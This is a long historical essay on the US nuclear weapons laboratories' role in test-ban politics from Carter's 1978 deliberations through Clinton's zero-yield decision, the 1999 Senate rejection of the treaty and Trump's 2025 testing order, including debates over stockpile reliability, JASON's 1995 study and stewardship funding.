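Agnew himself gave the best-known account of the meeting in *The View from San Diego*, an interview with Barb Mulkin for the magazine *Los Alamos Science*. By then, in about 1981, he was running General Atomic, a reactor company. He said that he and Batzel had talked to Carter for almost two hours and influenced him "with facts", so that Carter did not introduce the ban he had been planning. He had "no question" that they "turned Carter around", and his evidence was that they had made so many enemies on the other side.

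Agnew did not list the facts, but the directors' written advice from the same weeks gives a good idea of them. They answered questions from the White House on 5 May and again after a committee meeting on 27 June. Schlesinger summarised and forwarded the second set of answers in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant* (1978). He wrote that a three-year ban would be "clearly preferable" to a longer one because it would delay the loss of design skills. He expected a limited loss of safety and reliability, and thought a defect in an important weapon was unlikely.

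Schlesinger and the directors worried more about keeping their staff. They thought good designers would be hard to keep even for three years, so the government would have to show that it meant to resume testing and provide the money to restart. This was a much milder claim than the one Jones had used in May. The directors were saying that the laboratories would lose the people who could judge whether the weapons still worked, not that the weapons would fail within three years.

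Agnew thought people listened to the laboratories because "everyone knows you have nothing personal to gain". He presumably meant that he could not make money from the advice, which was true. But his advice included a request for resources and a promise of future tests for the laboratory he led. He also came to the subject with firm views, and told Mulkin he was "a lot more of a hawk" than Ronald Reagan.

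### Did they turn Carter around?

A 1983 article in Physics Today cited Carter's presidency as an important recent example of the laboratories' influence on policy. The order of events supports only part of Agnew's claim.

| Date in 1978 | Length of the proposed ban | Carter's position on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Until May | Indefinite | None allowed |
| 20 May | Five years | No kiloton tests during the ban. Tests for safety and reliability would resume afterwards unless other measures had kept the stockpile reliable |
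| June | Agnew and Batzel meet Carter | |
| By 11 July | Three years | Still no kiloton tests during the ban |
| 25 September | Three years | American negotiators receive instructions to tell the Soviets |

Carter had already abandoned a permanent ban when he met the two directors, so the meeting could not have caused that decision. Their earlier advice may have contributed to it, since the Chiefs had cited that advice. After the meeting he cut the ban from five years to three, which the directors preferred. The Chiefs may have influenced this change more than the directors did, since they had proposed three years in their own memorandum and Carter hoped the change would unite his government. At a meeting on 6 July, every agency said it would accept three years. Kerr told the meeting that the Energy Department could certify the weapons' reliability only with tests of 3 to 5 kilotons, but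 Carter still refused to allow them.

Carter still wanted a treaty. Burr quotes him telling his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in September that he was inclined "to go ahead with a 3-year treaty" and conclude it at the same time as SALT II, the agreement to limit long-range missiles and bombers.

SALT II is the best explanation for the delay. It needed 67 votes in the Senate, and in July Carter's political advisers warned him that sending the test ban there first would start a damaging fight. His communications director, Jerry Rafshoon, said the test ban was the more vulnerable of the two and would expose "divided voices in your administration". Carter decided that the test ban would not go to the Senate before SALT II "under any circumstances". The laboratory directors mattered here too, though less directly than Agnew supposed. In September, Schlesinger reminded Carter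 that opponents in Congress would draw on criticism from the Chiefs and the laboratories. Senators would have been suspicious of any treaty with Moscow in 1978, but two laboratory directors willing to testify that the test ban endangered the deterrent would have made the opponents' case far stronger.

The shorter ban also damaged the negotiations. In August Kerr told Congress that the Energy Department would support a three-year ban only if testing resumed automatically when it ended. Desai had already written to Carter, distressed by newspaper reports that the treaty would last three years and permit small tests. In November the Soviets accepted ten American-designed seismic stations on their territory, but they balked at elaborate monitoring for a treaty the Americans might let lapse. The Soviets suspected that the Americans wanted to collect three years of data on Soviet geology and then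 resume testing. A Soviet newspaper compared Kerr to the inhabitants of Laputa in *Gulliver's Travels*, who live in constant fear of cosmic disasters.

Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, believed that negotiators could settle the remaining issues in September 1978. If they were right, Carter lost his best opportunity because of that summer's compromises and delays. In January 1979 he himself added to the confusion by offering to help China move its nuclear tests underground. York, Livermore's first director, took over the American delegation that year and later described the negotiations in *Making Weapons, Talking Peace* (1988). He inherited a dispute with the Soviets, who wanted Britain to accept ten seismic stations as well. The British thought this absurd for a country of their size and would take only one.

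Events abroad then ended the test ban's chances. The Iranian revolution of early 1979 closed American listening posts that had monitored Soviet missile tests, which made it harder to assure senators that the United States could verify SALT II. The test ban had to wait for SALT II. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside. After that, in York's words, "all was lost". The test ban talks continued without much purpose until the end of Carter's term.

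Agnew and Batzel helped shrink the treaty and probably helped delay it, but they did not stop it by themselves. Without them, Carter might have signed a five-year ban before the end of 1978. Senate approval would have been much less likely, since SALT II never reached a vote even though it had more support inside the government.

### Reagan and the X-ray laser

Under President Reagan, the laboratories no longer had to argue against a president who wanted a ban. Reagan decided in July 1982 not to resume the talks. His officials complained about verification and later said openly that the United States would need to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

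Some of their scientists now had a new reason to test: the X-ray laser, a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. The bomb's radiation would make the rods give off intense beams of X-rays just before the explosion destroyed them. A single bomb in space might shoot down many missiles this way. Livermore began testing the idea underground around 1980. Only a nuclear explosion could supply enough energy, so a comprehensive ban would have ended the project.

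In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that the X-ray laser was ready to enter its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of Livermore's weapons work, knew that it was still a research project with basic questions unanswered. He drafted a letter correcting Teller, but Batzel would not let him send it. A year later Teller told Paul Nitze, the arms control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about an advanced version that might produce as many as 100,000 separate beams. Woodruff again failed to get a correction sent. In October 1985 he resigned as associate director but stayed at the laboratory.

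The measurements were also unreliable. Los Alamos physicists suspected that mirrors in Livermore's detectors gave off their own light when X-rays hit them, which made the laser look brighter than it was. Later tests confirmed their suspicion, and the project ended in 1992 without producing a weapon.

Woodruff had run a large programme of weapons tests and did not oppose testing. He thought the laser deserved research, but he objected to what the laboratory told the government, and he lost that dispute even though he was the official responsible for the work. Because of secrecy, almost no outsider could have corrected the laboratory's claims for him. The reliability argument, by contrast, was publicly challenged by some of the best-qualified people in the country.

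### How a warhead might stop working

In the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a hollow plutonium core to produce the fission explosion that triggers the second stage. A little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, then fuse inside the core and release neutrons that greatly increase the fission, a process known as boosting. If boosting falls short, the second stage, which produces most of the yield, may hardly work. Kerr therefore asked for tests of 3 to 5 kilotons, which would have been large enough to check whether a primary was boosting.

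Ageing is the obvious danger. Explosives can crack or break down, metals corrode, and glues and plastics give off gases that damage other parts. About 5.5% of the tritium decays each year, so technicians have to replace it on a schedule.

On 15 August 1978, Norris Bradbury, J. Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that tests were not the way to deal with such problems. Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, and Mark had led its theoretical division for about as long. Garwin, an IBM physicist, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and still advised the government. The date comes from Garwin's list of publications, which also shows that the Congressional Record printed the letter the next day.

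They said that inspectors had always kept the stockpile reliable mainly by taking weapons apart, examining the parts, and exploding complete devices with harmless material in place of the plutonium or uranium. If a part had deteriorated, the factories made a new one. The laboratories had very rarely exploded a weapon from the stockpile to check that it worked, and had hardly ever needed a nuclear test to solve a problem found by inspection. A comprehensive ban would not affect any of this routine work.

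Simple statistics support them. Nuclear tests are a poor way to find out how many weapons in a large stockpile are defective. If one in ten warheads of a certain type has a fault, exploding one warhead gives a 10% chance of finding the fault, and exploding ten gives about 65%. Taking apart 22 gives about 90%, at far lower cost.

The laboratories reasonably replied that inspectors could find a change in a warhead without knowing whether it mattered. A hairline crack in the explosive might be harmless, or it might keep the explosive from compressing the plutonium properly. Designers could calculate the effect, but their computer models depended on past tests and might not cover the new condition. A replacement part might not match the old one. Brown had pointed out in his memorandum that the United States could not reproduce every material or manufacturing process exactly, partly because newer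 safety and environmental rules might forbid some of them. Each small substitution might be harmless by itself, but after twenty years of them, nobody could be sure that the warhead would still perform like the one its designers had tested.

The letter recommended changing the weapons as little as possible and making an effort to obtain the original materials. Without tests, a laboratory that kept improving its weapons would run into problems that careful copying would largely avoid. So the two sides disagreed partly about whether designers would have the discipline to leave a working weapon alone.

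The laboratories might also have designed weapons that were easier to reproduce. Brown's memorandum explains that the American stockpile consisted mainly of "high-technology warheads", each fitted closely to its missile and designed above all to save weight and scarce nuclear material. A heavier primary with a higher yield would tolerate small changes in its parts. Officials called such a weapon "wooden", because it could sit on a shelf and need little attention. Brown thought the Soviets might already have an advantage here, since their larger missiles could carry simpler, heavier warheads. He suggested up to ten more years of limited tests to help the United States switch to such weapons. The stockpile did depend on testing, but the laboratories and the armed forces had created much of that dependence by preferring the lightest possible weapons, which a government expecting a ban would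 not have requested.

### Fourteen warheads

The argument over a test ban resumed after Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. A year later the House of Representatives voted to ban nearly all tests above one kiloton if the Soviets did the same, but the measure did not become law. In 1987 Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and several colleagues wrote to Livermore about the reliability of nuclear weapons, and the laboratory produced two contradictory reports.

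Miller and colleagues, all Livermore managers, found that 14 of the 41 designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after they entered service. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, they said, only a nuclear test had revealed the problem. They concluded that the United States could not rely on inspection and copying alone.

Ray Kidder, a senior Livermore physicist, examined the same 14 designs in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987). He found that they had little bearing on the weapons of 1987. Most had gone into service without thorough testing, many during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 or shortly afterwards. After reviewing several classes of past tests, he judged that the existing weapons deserved high confidence and were robust enough for factories to remake without nuclear tests.

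The managers and Kidder drew opposite conclusions from the Polaris warhead, which Livermore completed during the moratorium. Its designers worried that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion, but they could not test a safer primary. Instead they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, which a motor would pull out when the crew armed the weapon. The wire became brittle with age, and in the mid-1960s the laboratory realised that a large share of the warheads would probably have failed. The managers blamed the halt in testing, while Kidder blamed the decision to deploy a new design before its testing was finished. By that reasoning, a permanent ban would not repeat the mistake if the old, proven designs stayed in service.

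In a second case, Los Alamos changed the chemical explosive in the warhead of the Sergeant, a short-range Army missile, during the moratorium and thought the change was safe. The warhead gave almost no yield when the laboratory tested it in 1963. The failure is a serious warning about replacing materials, but it also supports the letter to Carter, which advised against replacing them.

A cruise missile warhead of the early 1980s is harder for Kidder to explain away. It had gone into production after a normal series of tests, but released much less energy than expected when the laboratory tested it at low temperature. Kidder could say that the designers should have tested it cold before production, but designers who overlooked an important condition in 1981, with decades of experience and no moratorium, might have overlooked others.

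Kidder's interpretation of the count was still more convincing than the managers'. Most of the 14 cases were mistakes in new designs, some of them present from the first day, so they do not show that a third of proven designs would develop problems as they aged. The managers used the record of a laboratory that constantly introduced new weapons to predict what would happen if it stopped introducing them. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the laboratory directors have continued to vouch for the stockpile, as one would expect from Kidder's report.

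### What designers know but cannot write down

The laboratories' strongest argument was the one Schlesinger had stressed in 1978, that they would lose skilled people under a ban. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at Edinburgh, made the best defense of this argument. They interviewed American weapons designers and published their case in 1995.

They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into books and computer programs, from tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing the work beside someone who already knows how. The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. The designers told them that nuclear weapons depended on both kinds. The judgement that Miller and colleagues had warned Congress about losing was tacit, because a designer learned when to distrust the computer models by predicting the result of a test and then seeing what happened.

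MacKenzie and Spinardi drew support from the history of other countries' bombs. Most later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, though they should have been quick if written knowledge were enough. The British needed about five years, even though some of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviets needed four, even though spies had given them a detailed description of the American design. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because some later programmes had much less money and several had to wait for plutonium or enriched uranium more than for a design.

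The sociologists reasoned that if the knowledge could fade, a long enough halt to testing might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because anyone who wanted them would have to invent much of the technology again. They did not conclude that testing had to continue. Someone hoping for disarmament could welcome the loss of knowledge that Schlesinger and the directors had warned Carter about. The loss also mattered less to a government that wanted to keep its weapons but had no plans for new ones, since maintaining a proven design takes less creative judgement than inventing another.

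Manufacturing also depends on tacit knowledge, and factory workers may not know which of their habits are essential. In the 2000s, American engineers tried to remake a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for a submarine missile warhead. They followed the records, but the new batches were not right. They eventually worked out that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The first makers had never known they needed it, and modern purification was removing it. The problem delayed the work by years and cost tens of millions of dollars, but the engineers found the cause without a nuclear test.

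## Why did the laboratories accept an end to testing in the 1990s?

In 1987 Livermore's managers told Congress that the laboratories could not maintain nuclear weapons without tests. In August 1995 President Clinton decided to give up tests altogether, and said the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. The weapons had barely changed since 1987, but the Cold War had ended, Congress had turned against testing, and the government had offered the laboratories a great deal of money for a different kind of work.

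### How the tests stopped

The Soviet Union stopped testing first. The Princeton physicist von Hippel (2019) recounts in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* that an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked in February 1989 and that public anger forced the government to close the site. The Soviets tested once more, in the Arctic in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev declared a new moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin continued in Russia.

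The United States also had less reason to test, because President Bush had announced in 1992 that it would develop no new warhead designs. Los Alamos exploded the last American device on 23 September 1992. Nine days later Bush reluctantly signed a spending bill with a nine-month testing moratorium that Congress had attached. After that the law allowed up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996, when all American testing had to end unless another country was still testing. Each test had to check either a specific safety feature that the laboratories were adding to an existing weapon or, if the president certified that this was vital to national security, a weapon's reliability.

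In the spring of 1993, the request for all 15 tests reached Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, who had no background in weapons. She astonished her staff by asking to hear the arguments first. At the meeting that followed, the laboratories' leaders faced four outsiders: von Hippel; Ray Kidder, who had contradicted Livermore's managers in 1987; James Schlesinger; and Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on weapons for decades.

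George Miller, who presented Livermore's case, later said the laboratories wanted the tests to try a safer explosive in the Navy's warheads, fire one weapon of each type as a check, make weapons easier to manufacture, and fill gaps in their understanding of the physics. These were sensible aims for a design laboratory, but the law allowed few of them. The safer explosive would have made it less likely that an accident would scatter plutonium, as one did over Spanish farmland in 1966. But it would have made the warheads heavier and shortened the range of the Navy's missiles, and the Navy had already refused it. As far as von Hippel could tell, the laboratories had no specific worry about the reliability of any weapon. He and Kidder told O'Leary that they doubted the technical case for the tests.

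Drell and Schlesinger favoured testing for political reasons. Drell thought the administration would need the directors' support when a treaty reached the Senate, and would have to allow the tests to get it. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test. Engineers in Nevada had already hung the instruments for a joint test with Britain above a hole 1,600 feet deep. They planned to chill a British warhead with dry ice to see whether the cold of space affected it. The question was serious because an American cruise missile warhead had given a low yield in the cold a decade earlier.

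When O'Leary remained unconvinced, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, suggested a deal. Von Hippel recalls Narath saying, in effect, that the laboratories "could see it your way" if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. Von Hippel opposed testing and was writing 26 years later, so the wording may be unreliable. Narath also ran the laboratory that needed nuclear tests least. But the government soon adopted a policy much like the one he proposed.

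O'Leary took her conclusion to the National Security Council, where the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed. Clinton sided with her. On 3 July 1993 he extended the moratorium, saying that more tests might bring some improvements but would encourage other countries to resume. He threatened to prepare for new tests if another country broke the pause. China tested that October, but the United States still did not.

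### From a kiloton to four pounds

Negotiations for a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in 1994, and the nuclear powers had to decide how small an explosion had to be not to count as a test. According to IEER (2012), an American research institute, the United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to four pounds of TNT, Russia a few tens of tons, and France several hundred tons. China was willing to ban all explosions, but wanted a limit of several hundred tons if any were allowed. It feared that a lower limit would favour countries with more testing experience, which could learn more from very small tests.

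Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, described the American side of this argument in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded in 2001. In the spring of 1995, the three laboratory directors met military leaders and Energy Department officials in Omaha to explain what they could learn at each yield. Hecker said that tests of one kiloton would answer most questions about the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and that smaller tests would answer fewer. Most people at the meeting favoured a limit of a few hundred tons, which they thought would allow useful checks without allowing new bombs, and the Defense Department later asked for a limit of 500 tons.

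The laboratories disagreed about hydronuclear experiments, which release less energy than about four pounds of TNT. Los Alamos had used them during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to study whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion, and Hecker wanted to keep them. His counterparts at Livermore thought them less important, which suggests that the directors were not simply trying to keep every test they could.

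That summer General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the three directors to the Pentagon. He asked whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker answered that he could not honestly say yes, but he also could not promise that the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. He believed that if the directors had said yes, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing.

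The wording of Shalikashvili's question mattered a great deal. He asked what was indispensable, and Hecker could not claim that tests were. If Shalikashvili had asked which method was best, he would have heard a case for testing. Hecker had told Congress that same summer that testing was the easiest and best way to look after the weapons, and he never withdrew that opinion. He could therefore stop being an obstacle to a ban without changing his technical views.

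### The JASON study

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on secret technical questions. On 3 August 1995 it completed a study of whether the United States still needed nuclear tests. Drell led the study group of fourteen, which included Richard Garwin, who had signed the 1978 letter to Carter. Four other members had spent most of their careers at the weapons laboratories: John Richter and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos, Seymour Sack of Livermore and Robert Peurifoy of Sandia. Sack had designed the primaries of several weapons still in the stockpile.

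In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) examined every type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. For each type, they reviewed how its designers had tested and certified it, whether it was ageing, and how large its performance margin was. The margin is the lowest yield that designers expect from the primary minus the lowest yield that will set off the second stage. If designers expected at least 6 kilotons from the primary and the second stage needed at least 5, the margin would be 1 kiloton.

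The scientists found every margin adequate and thought technicians could widen all of them in simple ways, such as putting more boost gas in the primary or replacing the gas more often. They also reviewed past faults that had needed nuclear tests to find or fix, and judged that most had come from incomplete design work. Kidder had reached the same conclusion in 1987. They warned the laboratories against "improvements" that might make a weapon less reliable.

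Their less familiar argument was that a few years of small tests in the 1990s would not be enough. A test with a yield of about 500 tons lets designers see whether the boost gas ignites, and from that they can estimate the primary's full yield. Such tests would improve the theory of boosting, but the main doubts were about parts that factories would remake decades later, which these tests could not check. The laboratories would have to keep testing indefinitely, and a treaty that allowed this would no longer be a comprehensive ban.

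They were more critical of smaller tests. To keep the yield of a hydronuclear test below the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, designers have to alter the primary so drastically that they learn little about the real weapon's margin. If a serious fault appeared in the stockpile, the laboratories might need a test of more than 10 kilotons to prove that they had fixed it.

| Yield | What a test could show | The directors' view, as Hecker recalled it | Drell and colleagues' view |
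|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pounds | Whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion | Important to Los Alamos, less so to Livermore | No present or expected need |
| 100 tons | How fission proceeds before boosting | Of limited use | Partial and possibly misleading |
| 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites | Most people in Omaha wanted a limit of a few hundred tons | Useful only if tests continued indefinitely |
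| 1 kiloton | Most questions about existing weapons | Enough for most purposes | Outside the range they studied |
| Over 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a serious fault works | Not discussed in his account | Possibly necessary one day, after withdrawing from the treaty |

The most useful tests would have ruined the treaty because they were too large for other countries to tolerate, and smaller tests were of little use. The scientists concluded that the United States could join a permanent ban as long as it kept the right to withdraw.

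Some critics thought JASON was too friendly to the laboratories. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) reviewed JASON's 1994 study, which had endorsed the plan for maintaining weapons without tests. He complained that many members, including Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department, and that the department had not asked them which of its expensive projects were essential. These ties are a reason to be cautious about JASON's enthusiasm for new facilities, but a weaker reason to doubt its conclusion about tests, which went against what most of the directors and officials in Omaha had wanted.

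On 11 August 1995, President Clinton said he would negotiate a "true zero yield" treaty and expected the decision to speed up the talks (Clinton, 1995, *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*). The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* reported that he had rejected the Defense Department's request for 500-ton tests. He also gave up four-pound tests. France had endorsed a total ban the day before, but planned to finish a last series of tests in the Pacific first.

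### Stewardship as a programme and as a bargain

Stockpile stewardship is the program for maintaining the weapons without nuclear explosions. It keeps the inspections and mock implosions that Bradbury, Mark and Garwin had described to Carter. Physicists also run subcritical experiments in tunnels in Nevada. These experiments use real plutonium, but they use too little of it, or compress it too weakly, to sustain a chain reaction. Supercomputers simulate the whole explosion, and designers check the simulations against these experiments and the records of more than a thousand past tests.

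Hecker described the plan as a race to build the new tools before the weapons designers retired. In 1995 people trusted the weapons largely because those who had designed and tested them were still at work. The laboratories needed these designers to judge whether the new tools gave sensible results.

Clinton attached six safeguards to the treaty, much as Kennedy had in 1963. *Fact Sheet*, from the US government's International Information Programs, lists commitments on stewardship, healthy laboratories, intelligence, monitoring and readiness to test. Under the last safeguard, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the defence and energy secretaries, advised by the laboratory directors and the military, could no longer certify a critical type of weapon. The White House (1995) also announced that this certification would take place every year. Hecker credited Shalikashvili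 with the idea of annual certification. The two men had discussed how hard it would be for a future director to tell a president, unprompted, that a weapon could no longer be trusted. A director would find it easier to give bad news if the government asked every year.

Shortly before the announcement, officials telephoned Hecker to ask for his support. He agreed on the condition that the policy include the safeguards, and asked them not to present him as an advocate of the treaty, because he was not one. He considered the ban a handicap that the president was entitled to impose. In a September statement on the future of the federal laboratories (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), the president said that assurances from O'Leary and the directors had allowed him to choose a zero-yield ban. His account is compatible with Hecker's but leaves out the directors'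 reluctance.

The laboratories got generous funding and new facilities in return for accepting a test ban. When von Hippel joined the White House science office in September 1993, he found a National Security Council official forcing the budget office to give the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, which the laboratories had great freedom to spend as they chose. Each director then named the investments his laboratory would need to support a ban. Los Alamos chose a machine that takes X-ray films of implosions from two angles, and Sandia chose a complex for making tiny electronic and mechanical parts. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, which aims 192 lasers at a pellet of hydrogen fuel. It cost $3.5 billion, and von Hippel calls it a lifeline for a laboratory that some officials considered redundant. In December 2022, about a decade later than planned, the facility produced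 more fusion energy than its lasers had delivered to the target.

Hecker recalled that Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons, used the treaty to win more money. Reis argued that politicians who wanted both a ban and reliable weapons would have to pay for them, and he took the laboratory directors to Congress and the budget office to make the case. International Information Programs reported that the government had spent $28 billion on stewardship between 1992 and October 1999, roughly $4 billion a year.

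Spending has since grown far beyond that. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Delusions*, a recent commentary, gives a figure of $25 billion a year, which seems to be the whole weapons budget, including factories and replacement warheads. The $3.6 billion of the mid-1990s would be nearly $8 billion in today's money, so the budget is now about three times the minimum that Clinton's officials defended. Von Hippel found that annual spending had passed Cold War levels by 2019, although the country had about 80% fewer operational weapons than at the Cold War's end. He thought it unfair to blame stewardship for all of the increase. Much of it pays for new factories, and he also suspected bad management.

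### The directors before the Senate

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996. A year later Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who led the opposition, sent the directors a list of questions. *Senate Hearing 105-267* contains replies from Hecker and from Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director. Hecker said later that Kyl had probably hoped to get a statement against the treaty. Instead, he had told Kyl that if he had to choose between a strong stewardship programme and an occasional test, he would choose stewardship. He thought a laboratory that only tested a weapon now and then would lose the clever people it needed when something went wrong.

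In October 1999 the Republican leadership suddenly scheduled a vote and left little time for hearings. The three directors testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October, alongside the energy secretary, Bill Richardson. Richardson warned that rejecting the treaty would declare "open season" for countries wanting to develop nuclear weapons (International Information Programs, 1999).

The directors were less united. Paul Robinson of Sandia, who had once negotiated limits on tests with the Soviets, opposed the treaty. He argued that the United States would obey a strict zero-yield limit while other countries might cheat with tests too small for monitors to detect. Tarter thought stewardship had an excellent chance of success if the government supported it strongly. John Browne, Hecker's successor at Los Alamos, also expressed confidence, with similar conditions. All three worried about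 ageing weapons and losing experienced staff.

Hecker thought Browne's testimony was exactly right, but that Browne and Tarter had failed to separate themselves from Robinson. People remembered the hearing as the one where three laboratory directors declined to support the treaty. The next day the three issued a joint statement saying that nobody could guarantee the weapons indefinitely without tests, but that they were confident a fully funded programme could maintain them. By then, opponents were citing the hearing as evidence that a ban might make the weapons less safe. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison's *Senate Floor Speech* called the new diagnostic tools "unbuilt and unproven". That was largely fair in 1999, because the laser and several other machines were years from completion.

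On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, well short of the 67 votes needed to approve it. Only four Republicans supported it. Afterwards the Armed Services Committee's Republican chairman, John Warner, said there was "no technical urgency" to test, according to International Information Programs, and many opponents said they still supported the moratorium. Some senators therefore used the directors' doubts to justify rejecting a permanent ban while keeping the moratorium.

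The directors' testimony probably did not decide the result. Kyl had been quietly collecting commitments against the treaty for months, and many Republicans doubted that anyone could verify it or that it would slow the spread of weapons. Even if all three directors had supported the treaty enthusiastically, they would have struggled to win over another 19 senators in a week, but their support would have deprived opponents of one of their most respectable arguments.

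### The old warnings after three decades

Senator Strom Thurmond wrongly predicted in June 1994 that America would "no longer be a nuclear power" early in the next century. Spring (1995), in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, repeated the warning for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and called Clinton's decision a major step towards making it come true. The laboratory directors have assessed the weapons every year since the mid-1990s. Senators Rosen and Heinrich (2025) wrote that the directors' reports, including the 2025 report, had consistently found the stockpile effective without explosive tests. The head of Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons, agreed.

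This record is good evidence against the claim that reliability would collapse within a few years, but it cannot prove that the weapons would work, because the United States has not exploded one since 1992. The laboratories also write the assessments on which everyone relies, and their interest has shifted from finding that only tests could keep the weapons reliable, as in 1987, to finding that stewardship works but remains difficult and expensive. An independent National Research Council committee also concluded in 2012 that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, which makes the directors' answer easier to believe.

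For years the laboratories wanted to build the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have had wider margins, like the "wooden" weapons that Harold Brown had favoured under Carter. Congress stopped paying for it in 2008. According to von Hippel, most of the weapons establishment had by then concluded that the tested designs were understood well enough to last indefinitely. The laboratories had also widened the margins of existing warheads by adding boost gas, one of the simple remedies that JASON had suggested.

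Plutonium was the hardest material to judge. As its atoms decay, they damage the surrounding metal and leave behind small amounts of helium. Only about one in 700 atoms of plutonium-239, the main kind in weapons, decays in fifty years. But in the 1990s no one had seen plutonium much older than that, and planners assumed that pits, the plutonium cores of primaries, might last only 45 to 60 years. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore made samples age at about sixteen times the normal rate by mixing in a form of plutonium that decays much faster. In 2006 they reported, and JASON agreed, that most types of pit would last at least a century. This weakened the case for the replacement warhead that the same laboratories were then promoting, and it is some of the best evidence that they could report findings against their own interest.

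The question of pit ageing is still open. In 2019 JASON called for more research on it and urged the government to start making pits again as a precaution, since the main factory had shut in 1989. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, is now trying to speed up production. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists do not think exists. New pits also revive the old worry that remade parts may not match the tested originals.

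Loss of skill is harder to measure. Most of the people who designed weapons with the help of tests have retired, and their successors base their judgement on experiments and computers. JASON's confidence in 1995 also rested on the assumption that the United States would not develop new designs. The NNSA is now working on replacement warheads, which it says will use nuclear parts based on tested designs. The old tests provide less evidence that these parts will work the more they differ from the originals.

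### Trump's call for new tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons because other countries had testing programmes. *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs such tests, soon described the planned tests as "noncritical explosions", which would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast. But Trump had told CBS that a country with nuclear weapons has to test them to know how they will work.

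Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, had already said at his Senate hearing in April 2025 that he would not advise explosive nuclear tests, although the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* notes that he called the decision "above [his] pay grade". In November CNN reported that Wright, Williams and laboratory officials would meet Trump, and that the Energy Department hoped to steer him towards a plan without nuclear explosions. A department spokesperson called the story incorrect, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DOE spokesperson* (2025).

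Serving directors have mostly given their views through the yearly assessments. But earlier in 2025 a Los Alamos weapons scientist told journalists that a test would not answer any question worth its cost. 404 Media's *Trump Orders Nuclear Testing As Nuke Workers Go Unpaid* repeated the remark. Former officials could speak more freely. Ernest Moniz, who sat beside the directors in 1999 and later became energy secretary, called testing unnecessary in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz* and cited the directors. Hecker told The New York Times, in *Trump’s Talk of Nuclear Tests Recalls Fears of the Cold War*, that the country could learn something from tests but had "much more to lose" by resuming them.

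The people responsible for America's old nuclear weapons say they do not need to test them. Supporters of testing cite the weapons' age. The Heritage Foundation's *The Necessity of Testing Our Nuclear Weapons* says the youngest American warhead is 36 years old, while Russia has largely replaced its weapons and China is adding about 100 a year. Old weapons do need new parts, and the United States may need to respond to other countries' new weapons, but neither fact means that an American test would help. Tests would also help China more than the United States, because China has carried out far fewer and has more to learn.

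The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that by late September 2026, eleven months after the announcement, the United States had not carried out a nuclear test and Trump had not repeated that it would. His administration had meanwhile accused China of a secret test. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was seeking an exchange of visits to nuclear sites. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech given on 9 October, still described renewed American testing as a threat. But by early December there was no sign that the order had led to a nuclear explosion.

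### What did the money buy?

Congress voted to end testing in 1992, and Clinton overruled his own senior advisers the following summer. Both decisions came before the laboratories had secured the stewardship budget, so the money did not bring about the end of testing. The directors could have bypassed O'Leary and appealed to Congress, but large Democratic majorities wanted a ban. After 1993 the directors were bargaining over what small tests they could still conduct and what they would get in place of the rest.

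Stewardship money did not stop Robinson from testifying against the treaty while his laboratory, Sandia, was receiving it, and he remained director for years afterwards. Some people in the military establishment said Hecker had sold out by taking the position he did. They had expected him to resist as Harold Agnew had under Carter.

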